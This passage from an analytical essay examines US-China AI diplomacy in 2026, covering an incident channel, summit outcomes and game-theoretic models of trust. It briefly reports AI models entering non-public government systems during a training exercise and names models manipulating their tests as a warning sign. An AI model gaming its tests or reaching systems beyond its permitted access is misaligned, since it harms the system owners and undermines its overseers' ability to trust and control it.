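Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, in effect describes an assurance game, but she does not think each side's confidence in the other has to come from trust. Her proposed pact would cover only catastrophes that neither country wants, leaving out privacy, censorship and military use, on which the two are unlikely to agree soon. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that each government does better by complying.

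With the earlier payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, suppose early detection raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 2, and penalties cut the payoff for racing alone from 7 to 5. The threshold belief then falls from 57 to 29 per cent, so a government could hold back even if it thought the other side more likely to cheat than to comply.

Somebody has to measure the warning signs. Amodei had proposed independent evaluators inside a company, but Wagman notes that they don't tell a rival government what is happening there. If foreign inspectors did the job instead, they might learn secrets that neither government wants to share, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

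### What the two governments agreed

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The official American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' statements.

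According to both texts, the governments would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage limits what either country may develop. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

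Allison's forecast of a hotline or a framework for talks was almost exactly right, but he may have had good clues. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend. CEPA published its forecasts on the Monday after those talks.

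Analysts disagreed about the value of the result. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts told the Associated Press that working groups could stop problems from escalating. In the same report (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

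### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after an alert. The governments had also not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

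Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

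The clearest result was about weapons. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Both versions are broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but nothing Bessent described would slow AI development. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead.

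Also that week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improved relationship.

### Why an incident channel needs less trust

Governments that distrust each other can still agree to a channel for incidents, because each loses very little if the other doesn't use it. Suppose two states are both racing, which gives each a payoff of 4 in the earlier example. A working channel adds 1 to each state's payoff, because each is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Running the channel reduces each state's payoff by 0.1, and it works only if both take part. A state should then join if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will take part in good faith.

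A government would accept restraint only if it put the chance of its rival's good faith at 57 per cent or more. An expert who lowered that estimate from 65 to 30 per cent would therefore lead the government to reject restraint but still accept the channel. Both trusting and distrustful governments would sign what the United States and China signed in September, so their signatures are weak evidence of how far they trust each other. The doubts could not easily have prevented this agreement, even if they could have prevented a more ambitious one.

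Using the channel may take more trust than setting it up. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. Suppose an American model did something similar in a Chinese government network, and that if the United States stayed silent, there would be a 20 per cent chance of China treating the event as an attack, which would do the United States 10 units of harm. A warning that China believed would lower the chance to 5 per cent, reducing the expected harm by 1.5 units. But sending the warning would itself do 1 unit of harm, because it would be embarrassing and might reveal a weakness. The United States should then send the warning only if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will believe it.

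Agreed rules could lower that figure. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow progress. If such rules reduced the downside of a warning from 1 to 0.5, the United States would need to be only one-third sure that China would believe it. Public claims that China would use the channel to disguise attacks could have the opposite effect, because Chinese officials might then expect Washington to ignore their warnings.

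### Three explanations for the modest result

There are three possible explanations for why the result matched the analysts' doubts. The doubts may have led the governments to attempt less. The governments may already have ruled out limits, in which case the analysts predicted the result without influencing it. Or the doubts may have had no effect, even though other events could still have persuaded the governments to make a more ambitious agreement.

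| | Doubts lowered ambitions | Positions were already fixed | Doubts had no effect, but positions could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plans shrink after the doubts appear | Limits are off the table before the doubts and stay off | Plans change after other events, such as accidents |
| Private positions | Both governments would consider limits if they were sure of each other | At least one refuses limits even if it is sure of the other | Both would consider limits, and neither takes account of the analysts |
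| Officials' own words | Officials cite the analysts or a new fear of cheating | Officials give the same reasons before and after | Officials explain changes by other events |

The timing counts against the idea that the September doubts lowered the two governments' ambitions. In May they had agreed only to talk. By the end of September, after two weeks of pessimistic commentary, they had added an incident channel. By 14 September, before most of the doubts in the table appeared, Trump had also dismissed calls for a slowdown. No public evidence suggests that either government planned limits and then dropped them.

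Dates alone can't rule out that an older, more general pessimism shaped the plans. Specialists were doubtful in May, and many people had called an AI treaty hopeless long before that. If their view kept limits off the agenda from the start, the plans would have been modest throughout, just as they would have been if the governments had never wanted limits.

The addition of the incident channel fits the idea that events could influence the two governments. The hacking by American models in July gave both an obvious reason to want one. OpenAI's call for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure is a less likely cause, because it came in the week of the summit, when Bessent was already pursuing an incident channel with Chinese officials. But a government can welcome such a channel and still refuse any limit on development, so its addition is no evidence that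 either government's position on limits could have changed.

The governments' private positions matter most but are the hardest to check, because their negotiating papers are secret. Trump's public reasons suggest that he did not want limits. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that regulation would help China. A leader who would accept limits if China did, but feared accepting them alone, could also have made the second remark. But in November Trump opposed global rules, which in principle would bind China too. That makes it more likely that the American position did not depend on what China did, although he may have opposed global rules partly because he expected China to break them.

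China's position is less clear. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, had called for more dialogue the week before. These statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a government that wanted to slow only its rival would make them too.

None of the officials quoted here gave the analysts' doubts as a reason for attempting less. The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei, in which it said that fearmongering would disrupt AI governance, comes closest to official evidence that an expert's words can damage cooperation. But the ministry was responding to an essay that proposed restrictions on China, and Beijing still agreed to the dialogue 12 days after the reply. The record best fits the explanation that the American position was fixed, and it gives little support to the claim that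 the September doubts changed the result.

### What a single summit can establish

A modest result was likely whether or not the doubts mattered. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the doubts led the governments to attempt less. If a modest result was 90 per cent likely in that case and 80 per cent likely otherwise, the result should raise her estimate only to 22 per cent. Analysts may also have been pessimistic because officials had already told them to expect little, as in the earlier cases of reverse causation.

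A document could change her mind much more. Suppose she found a memo in which officials dropped a proposed limit and gave the public doubts as their reason. She might think such a memo 30 per cent likely if the doubts had mattered and 2 per cent likely if they hadn't, since officials sometimes use experts as an excuse. Her estimate would then rise from 22 to 81 per cent.

Without such a document, she would need to compare the summit with a similar one at which experts were more hopeful. Comparing AI with other subjects at the same summit would be a poor substitute. The two leaders endorsed reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a far more specific commitment than any they made on AI. But those goods were mostly non-sensitive, and a country can restore a tariff soon after it catches the other side cheating. It may have no such remedy if a rival gains a decisive lead in AI. This difference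 in stakes could explain the difference in results even if experts had been equally hopeful about both.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Another modest result would add little evidence, because the meeting will involve the same leaders and the same rivalry. An agreement to limit AI development would be more informative, because it would show that neither government's position was fixed and that public doubt was not enough to prevent a deal.
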